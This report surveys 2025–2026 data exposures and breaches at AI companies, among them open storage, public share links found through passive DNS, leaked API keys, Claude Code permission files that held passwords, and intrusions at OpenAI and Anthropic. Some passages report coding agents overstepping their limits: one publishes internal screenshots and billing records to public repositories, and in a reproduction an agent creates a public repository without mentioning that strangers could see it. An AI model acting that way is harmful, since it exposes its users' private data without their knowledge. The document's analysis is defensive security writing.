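A few days before the Claude Code leak in March 2026, anyone on the internet could access close to 3,000 unpublished files in Anthropic's content management system, the software that stores and publishes its website's pages. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that every file staff uploaded was public unless someone set it to private. The system required no login and returned information about its files to anyone who knew how to query it,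 so a stranger could find a file without knowing its name or a page that linked to it.

According to Quartz, Nolan found the files, and Fortune asked two security researchers to assess them. Most seemed to be leftover banners, logos and other images from blog posts. But the files also included details of a private retreat for European chief executives, an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft blog post announcing a model called Mythos. The draft described Mythos as the most capable model Anthropic had trained. Nolan later reported that the draft also warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks and introduced a new class of model, larger and more expensive than Opus, then the top of Anthropic's range.

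Fortune (2026) told Anthropic about the files on Thursday 26 March, and the company stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents. Anthropic also confirmed that it was testing a new model with some customers. It is unclear how long the files had been open, but since the default applied to each upload, a file may have been public from the day someone added it.

Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error in the CMS configuration" of an outside supplier's tool and said its own AI tools played no part. It described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data, core infrastructure or AI systems. Human error is a fair description, but the default made errors likely. As with an `.npmignore` list, files stayed private only if staff remembered to exclude them. Staff had to change a setting for each private file, and the website looked the same if they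 forgot.

### A download link to a whole storage account

Microsoft's AI researchers made a different mistake, which became public in 2023. They had published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading the files from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The link included a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed piece of text that gives anyone who has it access to a storage account. The person who creates a token chooses what it covers, what its holder may do and when it expires. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by Wiz, the cloud-security company that found the link, describes the settings the researchers chose.

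| Setting | What the token allowed | What the download needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files covered | The entire storage account | The published models |
| Permissions | Full control, including deleting and overwriting | Reading |
| Expiry | 6 October 2051 | A date when someone would review the link |

Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data. This included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The size of the data didn't prevent its exposure, because sharing a link to an account doesn't require moving the files in it.

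With permission to overwrite files, an attacker could also have replaced the models with malicious versions. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so anyone who then followed Microsoft's own instructions would have downloaded and run the attacker's code.

Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. Microsoft's researchers first posted it on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone extended the expiry date by 30 years. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link's access token two days later. If the token had the same permissions from the start, the data was open for almost three years.

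Microsoft (2023) said that the backups belonged to two former employees, that no customer data was exposed and that the mistake had put no other internal services at risk. Wiz reported that the backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, which makes Microsoft's last claim harder to assess. The passwords may have been out of date, but only Microsoft could check. Microsoft did not say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the token.

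The two companies also disagree about how much the token system was to blame. Microsoft said that the system had no security flaw and that customers should handle tokens like any other secret. Wiz argued that tokens of this type are unsafe for sharing files with outsiders. The creator's browser signs the token, so Azure keeps no record of it, and an administrator who inspects the account sees only that the account is private. The administrator can cancel a token only by replacing the key that signed it, which also disables every other token signed with that key.

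Wiz sells cloud-security tools and Microsoft sells Azure, so each had a commercial reason for its emphasis, but their accounts are compatible. The token worked as its settings allowed, and those settings were very hard for anyone else at Microsoft to see. Microsoft said it was making the feature safer by default.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek left open a database that gave every visitor full control without a password or token. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz's researchers found it within minutes of starting to look.

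Wiz started with about 30 DeepSeek web addresses, most of which led to ordinary pages such as the chatbot and its documentation. The researchers then checked for services on other ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. Web pages normally use ports 80 and 443. Wiz found the database on ports 8123 and 9000, and it included a page where visitors could type and run commands.

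One command listed the tables in the database. A table of logs held more than a million entries, including users' chats, details of internal systems and API keys. The researchers said they only listed what was there. Depending on the database's settings, an attacker might also have been able to copy files from the server.

DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. The log entries began on 6 January, so those records were open for less than a month. The entries don't establish when the database became public, which could have been before or after that date.

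### Links that work as keys

Many services let a user share a page with "anyone with the link". The page has no password, so it stays private only if strangers don't find the address. Grok Build, a tool that turns written descriptions into apps, published each app this way unless its creator chose a stricter setting. SpaceXSI, formed by the merger of SpaceX and xAI, runs the service and gives every published app its own address ending in `grok.me`.

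The addresses usually consisted of random words. According to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, they had up to 38 bits of randomness. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so 38 bits allow 2<sup>38</sup>, or about 275 billion, addresses. Three words from a list of about 6,500 would give that many combinations.

Someone who tried 1,000 addresses a second would need more than four years, on average, to find one particular app. They would find some app roughly every two hours, because there are about 37,600 live apps among the 275 billion possible addresses. But most apps contain nothing valuable, and the company could easily notice and block that many failed requests. Short names are much easier to guess. xAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026) includes the example `driver.grok.me`, which someone could find by trying words from a dictionary.

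Claroc, a company that specializes in the security of AI-built apps, didn't have to guess. Before a browser can open a page, it has to look up the server's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), which works like a phone book for the internet. The lookup includes the host name, the part of a web address that identifies the server, but not the path, which comes after it. In these two made-up addresses, the random words are the same:

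| Web address | What the DNS lookup reveals |
| --- | --- |
| `amber-violin-harbor.example.com` | `amber-violin-harbor.example.com` |
| `example.com/amber-violin-harbor` | `example.com` |

Punto Informatico's *App generate con l'AI* explains that passive DNS services collect DNS lookups from servers they run or buy the data from others. The first click by an invited visitor can therefore put the address in a commercial database. Infobae's *Más de 35.000 aplicaciones creadas con Grok quedaron abiertas a cualquiera* (2026) notes that subscribers can search such a database by pattern, such as every name ending in `grok.me`. Adding more random words to the names would not have helped, because the database lists each name in full.

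IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* reports that Google puts the random part of its sharing links in the path, where DNS doesn't record it. Anyone who receives a forwarded link can still use it, but strangers can't use DNS records to list all the links.

### What the Grok Build links opened

Claroc tested 43,551 addresses and found 37,571 live apps, according to Cybernews' *Grok's security blind spot exposed users and Musk's company secrets*. Of these, 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a login. Most were harmless games, calculators and landing pages. Claroc estimated that about one in ten contained personal information or internal business data and about 2% held something serious.

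The Russian article *Grok Build открыл без пароля 35 578 приложений* (2026) estimates the larger group at 650 to 800 apps. That looks like a mix-up, because 2% of the 35,578 open apps is about 710, while a tenth is more than 3,500.

One app contained the laboratory results of a patient in intensive care, and another listed more than 3,500 employees of a hospital group. A contractor's timesheet app included the passwords for 18 accounts in the code it sent to every visitor's browser. Employees of SpaceXSI and its social network X had made 24 of the open apps. Those apps contained a confidential plan for training a new salesperson, a map of 594 customer accounts and a confidential advertising proposal for a US federal agency. None of the reports mentions model weights or the source code of Grok itself.

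Claroc notified SpaceXSI on 8 November 2026 and published its findings two days later. According to Infobae, SpaceXSI began removing its own apps within hours of receiving questions from the news site Ars Technica, but Engadget reported that the company had not done the same for other users' apps. xAI introduced the app builder in July, so no app could have been open for more than about four months.

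Semana's *Expertos advierten comportamientos inusuales en Grok* described the company's reply from SpaceXSI's account on X, which called the news report incorrect. The company said the problem concerned the app builder on grok.com, not Grok Build. However, xAI's announcement in August used the name Grok Build for the app builder on the web.

The company also said that apps stay private until their creators publish them, which takes several steps and a confirmation. Claroc replied that "Anyone with the link" was already selected when it published an app from its test account. These statements can both be true, because an app may be private before publication and open by default afterwards. The publishing screen pictured in xAI's announcement shows the same option, which partly supports Claroc's account. When Claroc tested ChatGPT, the default for sharing an app was "only me".

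Meta had a similar problem a month earlier with Muse, its AI agent. Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* reported that Claroc had found 6,800 links to shared conversations through passive DNS. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links*, this took a single query. Muse put each conversation's title in the host name, followed by a random code, so a stranger could pick out promising conversations before opening any. An example in РБК-Україна's *Скандал із безпекою Meta* begins with `q3-revenue-review`. Claroc reported the problem on 8 October, and Meta had paused the feature by 20 October.

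### Controls and their limits

Making files private by default, as Cloudflare's R2 storage does, would address the cause of Anthropic's exposure. If staff then forgot to publish an image, it would be missing from the website, and somebody would probably notice.

A private default doesn't help when people choose to share a file without understanding who can reach it. SpaceXSI said that its employees' accounts start on "Only you", yet 24 of their apps were open. If SpaceXSI is right about the default, employees changed the setting, perhaps because they thought "anyone with the link" meant only the people they sent it to. Claroc suggested warning creators when an app has a database but no login, which would at least alert them to the risk. It also suggested making addresses harder to predict, but this would help only if the unpredictable part were in the path.

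Microsoft recommends that storage links give access to as few files as possible, with only the permissions needed, and expire within an hour. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a person could copy about 45 gigabytes in an hour, while 38 terabytes would take about 35 days. A short expiry therefore limits how much someone can take, but it does little to protect code once a stranger has the link, because 45 gigabytes is more than 2,000 times the estimated size of the Claude Code source.

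A one-hour link is also useless for a public download that should work for years. Microsoft's researchers needed a lasting link, which may be why someone extended the old one by three decades. Wiz's advice to keep public files in a separate storage account suits this case better, because then even a token with excessive permissions can't reveal private data. An attacker could still use such a token to replace the public files, so the token should also be read-only.

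Requiring a login would have protected the Grok Build apps even after their addresses became known. The login also has to check whether the person should have access. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount* describes a test app, built by Claroc, that automatically admitted anyone with a Google account. A login also fails if the site's code gives every visitor the passwords, as the contractor's timesheet did. A login on Muse's shared pages would have hidden the conversations but not their titles, which were already in the DNS records.

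Companies can also scan their own systems from the outside, using the same methods as Wiz and Claroc. DeepSeek could have found its database by checking its own addresses for open ports, and SpaceXSI could have searched passive DNS for `grok.me`. Private files are harder to find in a system meant to serve public ones, because a scan shows which files are open but not which should be. Anthropic could have compared the files in its publishing system with those on its website and reviewed any that were missing from the website.

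Somebody then has to judge the results correctly. Microsoft's existing scans of its public repositories had detected this exposed token, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. It has since fixed the cause and expanded its checks to cover tokens with excessive permissions or distant expiry dates.

Outside researchers can't always do the checking for a company. Microsoft told Trend Micro that using a token to access someone else's data breaks the rules of its reward program, although researchers may report a suspicious token without trying it. Even after confirming a problem, the owner may be unable to tell who else found it. According to Wiz, Azure records the use of individual tokens only if the customer has turned on logging for the storage account, and logging costs extra.

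## Credentials and internal files published by developers and coding agents

Employees can also expose private material through their own accounts on code-hosting sites such as GitHub. Often they publish a credential left in a script or settings file. Coding agents have made such accidents easier, because they handle credentials and upload files while developers pay less attention to each step.

### Why deleting a leaked key is not enough

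A developer may type an API key into a script or keep it in a settings file in the same folder. Git, the program most developers use to record changes, saves the project's files in snapshots called commits. The command `git add .` selects every file in the folder except those excluded by an ignore rule, so it's easy to include the key by accident. If the developer then uploads the commits to a public repository with `git push`, anyone can read the key.

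Suppose a developer uploads a key on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday. The history then looks like this:

```
a41c9e2  Remove API key     (Tuesday)
5d07b38  Add test script    (Monday)
```

Anyone with a copy of the repository can type `git show 5d07b38:test.py` to print Monday's script, including the key. The developer can rewrite the history to remove the key, but that doesn't change the copies other people have made on their own computers or in their GitHub accounts.

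Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reported that Hush Security checked up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 settings files with credentials. In 243 cases, someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it in the file's history.

The only reliable fix for a leaked key is to revoke it, so that the service that issued it stops accepting it. Every copy then becomes useless. This makes a leaked key easier to deal with than leaked source code, although revoking it can't recover anything a stranger has already taken.

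Developers are often slow to revoke leaked keys, perhaps because revoking a key breaks any program that still uses it. GitGuardian (2025), a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reported that 70% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still worked.

### Keys to xAI's models

Two keys to xAI's models appeared on GitHub in 2025. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in May that a technical employee at xAI had left one in a public repository. GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, including the unreleased grok-2.5V and others with names like `tweet-rejector` and `grok-spacex-2024-11-04`. Some seemed to have been trained further on data from SpaceX or Tesla.

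The key let its holder send questions to the models on xAI's servers. It didn't provide the weights, so xAI could end the access by revoking the key. Until then, anyone who found the key could have tried to get the models to reveal what they had learned from internal data. KrebsOnSecurity did not report that anyone had tried.

GitGuardian's automatic system had alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its reward program for outside researchers, and the repository disappeared a few hours later.

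In July, a second report by KrebsOnSecurity (2025) described a similar mistake by Marko Elez, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). On 13 July, Elez uploaded a script called `agent.py` containing a key to at least 52 xAI models, the newest created four days earlier. The repository was removed soon after Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant, emailed a warning, but Caturegli said the key still worked when the article appeared the next day.

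The July article also called the person behind the earlier leak a DOGE employee, while the May article had mentioned only a job at xAI.

### Wiz's survey of AI companies

In 2025, Wiz searched for secrets leaked by the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies that includes Anthropic. It left out a few that had no presence on GitHub. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified leaks at 65% of the rest, or roughly 30 companies.

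The rate is high partly because Wiz searched thoroughly, checking old commits, deleted copies of repositories, logs from automated workflows, and the personal repositories of employees and contributors. One company had a leak despite having no public repositories of its own. The largest company without a leak had 60 public repositories, so leaks aren't inevitable.

The 65% figure doesn't show how serious the leaks were, because it counts a company that leaked one minor key the same as a company that exposed its models. In one of the worse cases Wiz described, an unnamed company had leaked a token that gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site for storing and sharing models. The site stores models as downloadable files, so the token may have let a stranger copy the weights. Other keys belonging to the company's employees exposed training data for many private models.

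Almost half of Wiz's warnings either did not reach the affected company or received no reply. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, fixed their leaks promptly.

### Passwords saved with approved commands

Claude Code can ask a developer for permission before running a command. If the developer chose "Yes, and don't ask again", it saved a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. Suppose the agent needed to count the customers in a database whose password was `tangerine`. The file might then contain these rules:

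```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=tangerine psql -h db.example.com -c 'SELECT count(*) FROM customers')"
    ]
  }
}
```

The database rule includes the password because it allows only that exact command, while the `npm test` rule is a pattern that allows a group of commands.

Claude Code added the file to a list of files for Git to ignore, to keep it private. But it used the developer's personal list, which stays on one computer, instead of the project's `.gitignore`, according to GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*. The protection therefore didn't apply if someone copied the project to another machine. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that it also failed if someone had already committed the file, or if the folder became a repository only later.

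In November 2026, the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. About 1.1% contained at least one secret, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Apiiro then also searched older versions of the file, settings that teams share on purpose, and saved conversations with agents, bringing the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

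GitGuardian's count was much higher, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). The count included everything uploaded since January 2025, including anything later deleted.

| Count | Secrets | Repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apiiro, current copies of the file | 1,379 | 1,105 |
| Apiiro, wider search | 2,539 | 1,994 |
| GitGuardian, all uploads from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 | 23,276 |

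Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, though one organization confirmed that its key did. GitGuardian detected 31,088 secrets, of which 5,343 (17%) worked at the time. Most of the repositories in Apiiro's study belonged to individuals, but 63 organizations were also affected. One had exposed the password of the owner of a medical-records database.

Boris Cherny responded on Hacker News that Claude Code automatically excludes the file when creating it, so people must have created and uploaded the exposed copies by hand. GitGuardian's evidence contradicts the claim that people created them by hand. In the about 3,000 cases it examined, every secret was in a rule with the exact form that Claude Code's permission prompt writes.

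Apiiro's data casts doubt on the second part. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories (49%), a commit that changed the settings file listed Claude as a co-author. This suggests that Claude often helped commit the file, but it doesn't prove that Claude chose to publish a secret. The developer may have told it to commit everything or made the repository public later, or the commit may have changed a line other than the one containing the secret.

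Cherny said that Claude Code had not removed secrets in the past because other tools do this, but that the team was looking for ways to prevent the problem. The team planned to try basic secret scanning but acknowledged that this might not be a solution. Cherny also recommended auto mode, in which a separate model reviews commands in place of the user, according to Anthropic's documentation. Cherny agreed when a reader pointed out that auto mode could save secrets in the same way.

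Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025. GitGuardian's monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, but GitGuardian did not know why.

The same file can also leak through a software release. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scan of npm packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that, of roughly 46,500 packages scanned, 428 included the file and 30 of those exposed credentials. A specific list of permitted files would have kept the file out of the packages.

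Other agents' settings have similar problems. Hush studied about 82,000 files that connect coding agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. In these files, 12% of the credential fields contained what appeared to be a real credential.

### Screenshots in public repositories

Coding agents have also published internal images. Developers often ask an agent to change how a page looks and then submit the change for review, in what GitHub calls a pull request, with before-and-after screenshots. When a person attaches images to a pull request in a web browser, only people with access to the repository can see them, according to *gh-image* (drogers0, 2026).

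Agents usually work through GitHub's command-line tool, which had no way to attach images until September 2026. Images linked from the private repository appeared broken to the reviewer, because GitHub fetches linked images without logging in. Some agents therefore created a public repository for the screenshots.

*PixelLeak*, a September 2026 study by the security company Glow, reported finding more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* gives the number of organizations as 343. One was a frontier AI lab, but Glow did not name it or describe what its images showed.

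At a large manufacturer, an agent published billing records while showing that it had fixed an internal page. At a software company, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months from release.

Glow reproduced the behavior with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model. It asked the agent to change the color of a heading in a Minesweeper game, and the agent created a public repository for two screenshots. In the reasoning Glow quoted, the agent called this the only way to let reviewers see the images without adding files to the project. That was wrong, because a tool such as enthus-appdev's *gh-attach* can store images in a hidden part of the private repository. The agent also didn't mention in the quoted reasoning that strangers could see the screenshots.

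The test shows that an agent can make this mistake, but not how often agents do. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) noted that Glow had not said whether any outsider had taken the images, or explained how it found or counted them. Outsiders therefore can't check the total, or how Glow distinguished images published by agents from those published by people.

About a third of the affected organizations, including an AI company that is probably the same frontier lab, had developers who used a tool called gitshot. Its instructions explain that it creates a public repository by default, and they include a privacy notice. In these cases, the agent or developer used the tool as designed rather than inventing a risky workaround. Glow said that at several large organizations the agent had found the tool on its own, but did not give a number. Mynavi News noted that the upload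 method in the other cases is unknown.

GitHub added image attachments to its command-line tool on 1 September, four weeks before Glow published its findings. Agents that use the new option no longer need a public repository, but the images they published earlier stay online until somebody removes them. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that 93% of the cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames, so a company that checks only its official GitHub account would miss them.

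### How secret scanning works

A secret scanner searches files for text that looks like a credential. Credentials with a fixed format are the easiest to find. Some GitLab tokens, for example, start with `glpat-`, so a scanner can look for those characters followed by a string of the right length.

Scanners can also look for randomness, often measured as Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

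Here *p* is the share of the string that each character makes up, and the sum covers every different character in it. A key made of 20 different characters scores 4.32 bits per character. The password `tangerine` scores 2.73, less than the 3.12 of `monthlyFee`, the harmless function name in `price.ts`. A scanner sensitive enough to catch this password by its entropy would also flag a lot of ordinary code.

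Scanners can use the text around a password to detect it. One could flag whatever follows `PGPASSWORD=`, for example, but it would need different rules for other programs, and some of the matches would be harmless placeholders. Apiiro found that two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, missed most such passwords. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files with secrets, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, and together they caught 81%. The true rate could be lower, because Apiiro's own search may have missed some secrets.

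Ordinary scanners don't read text in images, so they would also miss a password in a screenshot. Some don't recognize the keys of newer AI services. Wiz advised AI companies to make sure scanners can detect the keys they issue.

GitGuardian scans public repositories, so by the time it sends an alert, a stranger may already have the key. Push protection checks each commit when a developer uploads it and rejects the upload if it finds a secret, before the secret becomes public. GitHub's version mainly catches secrets in known formats, but GitGuardian reported that more than half of the leaks it detects are passwords and other secrets without a known format.

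Blocking a file by name avoids this problem. GitLab lets paying customers reject any upload that adds `.claude/settings.local.json`, whatever the file contains. The rule doesn't stop changes to a copy that is already in the repository, so a team has to remove existing copies first. It also doesn't catch passwords in other files or cover repositories in employees' personal accounts elsewhere.

It's safer to keep secrets out of commands. A developer can store the database password in an environment variable, a named value that the computer supplies when the command runs. The saved rule would then contain the variable's name instead of `tangerine`. Malware that searches developers' computers for saved passwords would also find less.

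Many companies keep credentials in a protected store called a secrets manager. GitGuardian found leaked credentials in 5.1% of 2,584 repositories that used one, compared with 4.6% of repositories overall. The rate may be higher because those projects handle more credentials, but some developers had also copied credentials from the manager into their code.

Quick expiry limits the damage when every other check fails, for credentials as well as storage links. A key that lasts an hour would have expired long before xAI dealt with GitGuardian's alert. But in Hush's study, 80% of the credentials with a known expiry policy didn't expire by default.

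## How one account or device opens private repositories

An employee's login usually opens several services through single sign-on, and employees often connect those services to one another, for example to let a coding agent work on the company's repositories. An attacker who gets into a minor service or a single laptop can sometimes follow these connections to the source code. In 2026, outsiders got into AI companies through OpenAI's public forum, a Mistral developer's machine, and the business software Anthropic uses for sales and staffing.

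### From OpenAI's public forum to its code

OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, discussion software made by another company, and people can sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how three researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, got from this forum to OpenAI's main repository in less than 72 hours:

1. Discourse passed certain uploaded images to libheif, an outside image-processing library. The installed version was out of date, and a flaw in it let the researchers run commands on the forum's server by uploading a specially made image.
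2. OpenAI's single sign-on system had a separate flaw. Whoever controlled the forum could take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of its active members, who didn't have to click on anything. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.
3. One of those members was an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex to the company's private repositories on GitHub.
4. The researchers told the employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request in the main repository, also called the monorepo.

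The pull request proved that they had access without requiring them to read any code. It was number 1,186,742 in the single sequence GitHub uses for a repository's pull requests and issues, which gives some idea of how much work goes through the repository. An attacker with the same access could probably have told Codex to search the code for valuable methods.

The researchers reported the sign-on flaw on 25 July through OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, and added the pull request as proof several hours later. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and paid them $6,500. They had found a route into the main repository, and the program's maximum award was $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025). But OpenAI said that the program explicitly excluded tests of the forum, and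 that the award was only for the flaw on its own side. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* is therefore only partly right in describing the researchers as working under the program.

*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates these events to June. That must be a mistake, because the researchers relied on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, according to *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了* (李). Hacktron's own timeline also gives July.

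An earlier model, Opus 4.8, had failed to get past a standard defense that randomizes where a program keeps its data in memory, but Opus 5 succeeded within hours of its release. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, argued that the real causes were the outdated library and the sign-on flaw. This argument convincingly explains how far the researchers got, since the image flaw alone would have given them access only to a forum.

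AI did make the first step much cheaper, though. The researchers spent less than $3,000 on it over two months, during which they also tested Slack, Meta and other companies. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) gives this figure as the cost of the OpenAI break-in alone. As far as the researchers know, only Shopify noticed them, although they sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the companies' image processors.

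### A worm on a developer's machine

Malware on a developer's machine can use the working credentials stored there, so it doesn't need a flaw in the login system. In May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites, and used it to spread a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one victim to the next. This kind of worm runs when a developer installs an infected package. It then collects the credentials on the machine and uses them to add itself to packages the developer has permission to publish.

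The attack reached Mistral, a French AI company, and involved one developer's device. Mistral (2026) listed ten poisoned versions of the packages that customers use to connect to its models, nine on npm and one on PyPI, the Python package registry. They stayed up for about three hours on the night of 11 May. The npm versions did no harm because they tried to run a file that didn't exist. On Linux machines, the PyPI version fetched a second program that collected credentials.

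Mistral said that the attack had no impact on its global infrastructure, and it closed the investigation on 14 May. The attackers claimed to have about 450 of Mistral's repositories. Both statements could be true, because someone with a developer's credentials can copy repositories without disturbing the company's servers, and Mistral's advisory to customers is about the packages and doesn't mention private code.

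If each repository were as large as the Claude Code source, 450 of them would total about 9 gigabytes and take 12 minutes to copy at 100 megabits per second. The count of 450 comes from the attackers, who benefit from a high number, and it may include small experiments and copies of public projects. Mistral denied in September that it had suffered a new breach, but that doesn't establish what the attackers took in May.

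### Anthropic's business software

Cathedral Systems, the startup that hacked into Anthropic, first spent several days trying to get into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then used AI agents to attack the outside programs that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents found a way in within 12 hours. Cathedral told Anthropic in early October, and The Washington Post reported the break-in on 26 October. Neither the Post nor Cathedral has publicly named the programs.

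Besides Slack messages, Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers. Anthropic said that the break-in affected a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and that nobody reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Outsiders can't verify this, but nothing in the press accounts of Cathedral's report contradicts it. Cathedral sells security services, so it would have had a strong reason to mention any source code it found.

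Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* adds that Anthropic informed federal officials.

Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Infobae objected that Cathedral still had time to read salaries and transcripts despite the monitoring. The criticism is fair, although the published statements don't give the time between the first alert and the cutoff.

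Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security consequences and broken the bounty program's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Its founders are former DOGE employees, including Marko Elez, who had published a key to xAI's models on GitHub the year before. Anthropic had its own reasons to play down the break-in. Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* noted that the news came out hours after the company filed for its stock market listing.

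Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better, but he also considered connections to outside programs a huge problem for every company. Several researchers quoted by Independent en Español called the cause a basic security failure in third-party software, not a sophisticated AI attack.

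Infobae describes every AI lab as two companies, one that closely guards the models and one that handles payroll and Slack chats with the same tools as any ordinary business. This helps explain why Cathedral failed against Anthropic's own software and then succeeded so quickly elsewhere. But the two sides overlap, because the people who build the models discuss them on Slack.

### Splitting the code by need

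An attacker who controls an employee's account can read whatever code that employee can. GitHub grants access to whole repositories, so a company that wants to hide one project from most of its engineers has to move it out of the monorepo.

The Reuters investigation in The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. People began raising concerns about OpenAI's security before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and some took their concerns to the board. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

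It isn't clear how much an attacker would gain from the monorepo. Deutscher cites unnamed sources who told The Wall Street Journal that the repository Hacktron reached holds "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". OpenAI says it doesn't contain the critical details of its models. Both descriptions may be true, because a training method can be valuable to a rival without being a critical detail of any one model. The Hacktron researchers avoided reading the code, so they can't settle the question.

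If a company splits access to its code so that each employee can read a random 5% of it, an attacker who takes over *n* accounts can expect to read 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> of the code.

| Accounts taken over | Code exposed in one shared repository | Code exposed if each account can read 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 10 | 100% | 40% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% |

Real access isn't random. Ten members of one team can read mostly the same code, so together they would expose less than 40%. A single administrator may have access to nearly everything. Still, the table suggests that splitting the code protects well against one stolen laptop but much less well against a flaw like the one in OpenAI's sign-on system, which put many accounts at risk at once.

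Access also tends to build up as people change teams and keep their old permissions. Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote in the post *The Defender's Window* that the company uses its models to look for accounts with more access than they need. The search has to include automated accounts, because one may be able to read every repository and has no colleagues who would notice unusual activity.

### Separate logins for public and internal services

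Hacktron stressed that an attacker who controlled any service with the same login, not just Discourse, could have used the sign-on flaw to take over accounts. Fixing the image library alone would have left OpenAI with this more serious flaw.

The simplest precaution is for employees to use a separate account on public services, with no connection to their work. An attacker who took over a public forum would then get an account that can't open the company's private repositories. This depends on employees remembering which account to use, so a company might also block work accounts from signing in to public services.

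A company can also design its login system so that each service receives a proof of identity that works only for that service. An attacker could not then use the forum's proof to enter Codex, even if employees logged in to the forum with their work accounts. Single sign-on should already work this way, but a company that relies on this safeguard alone has no protection if the login system contains a mistake.

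Brockman wrote that OpenAI is designing its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. If two controls each fail against 1% of attacks, and the failures are unrelated, both fail against only 0.01%. Single sign-on can make the failures related. ChatGPT and Codex trusted the same login, and Codex already had permission to use the repositories, so a single flaw got the researchers past every check. A company could make the checks more independent by requiring a physical security key before a coding agent opens a private repository.

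Coding agents need particular care because their accounts combine permissions that used to be separate. A ChatGPT or Codex account can be connected to GitHub, Slack, Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive, and anyone who takes over the account may be able to use them all. 李 recommended protecting agents' credentials almost as strictly as an administrator's. An employee could connect the agent to one repository for one task and disconnect it afterwards. This limits what an attacker can reach on a given day, but removes some of the convenience that leads people to use agents.

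### Short-lived credentials

Mistral told affected customers to replace every secret accessible from an infected machine. On a developer's laptop, that may mean dozens of keys, and the developer has to remember them all. If most keys expire within hours, there are fewer to replace.

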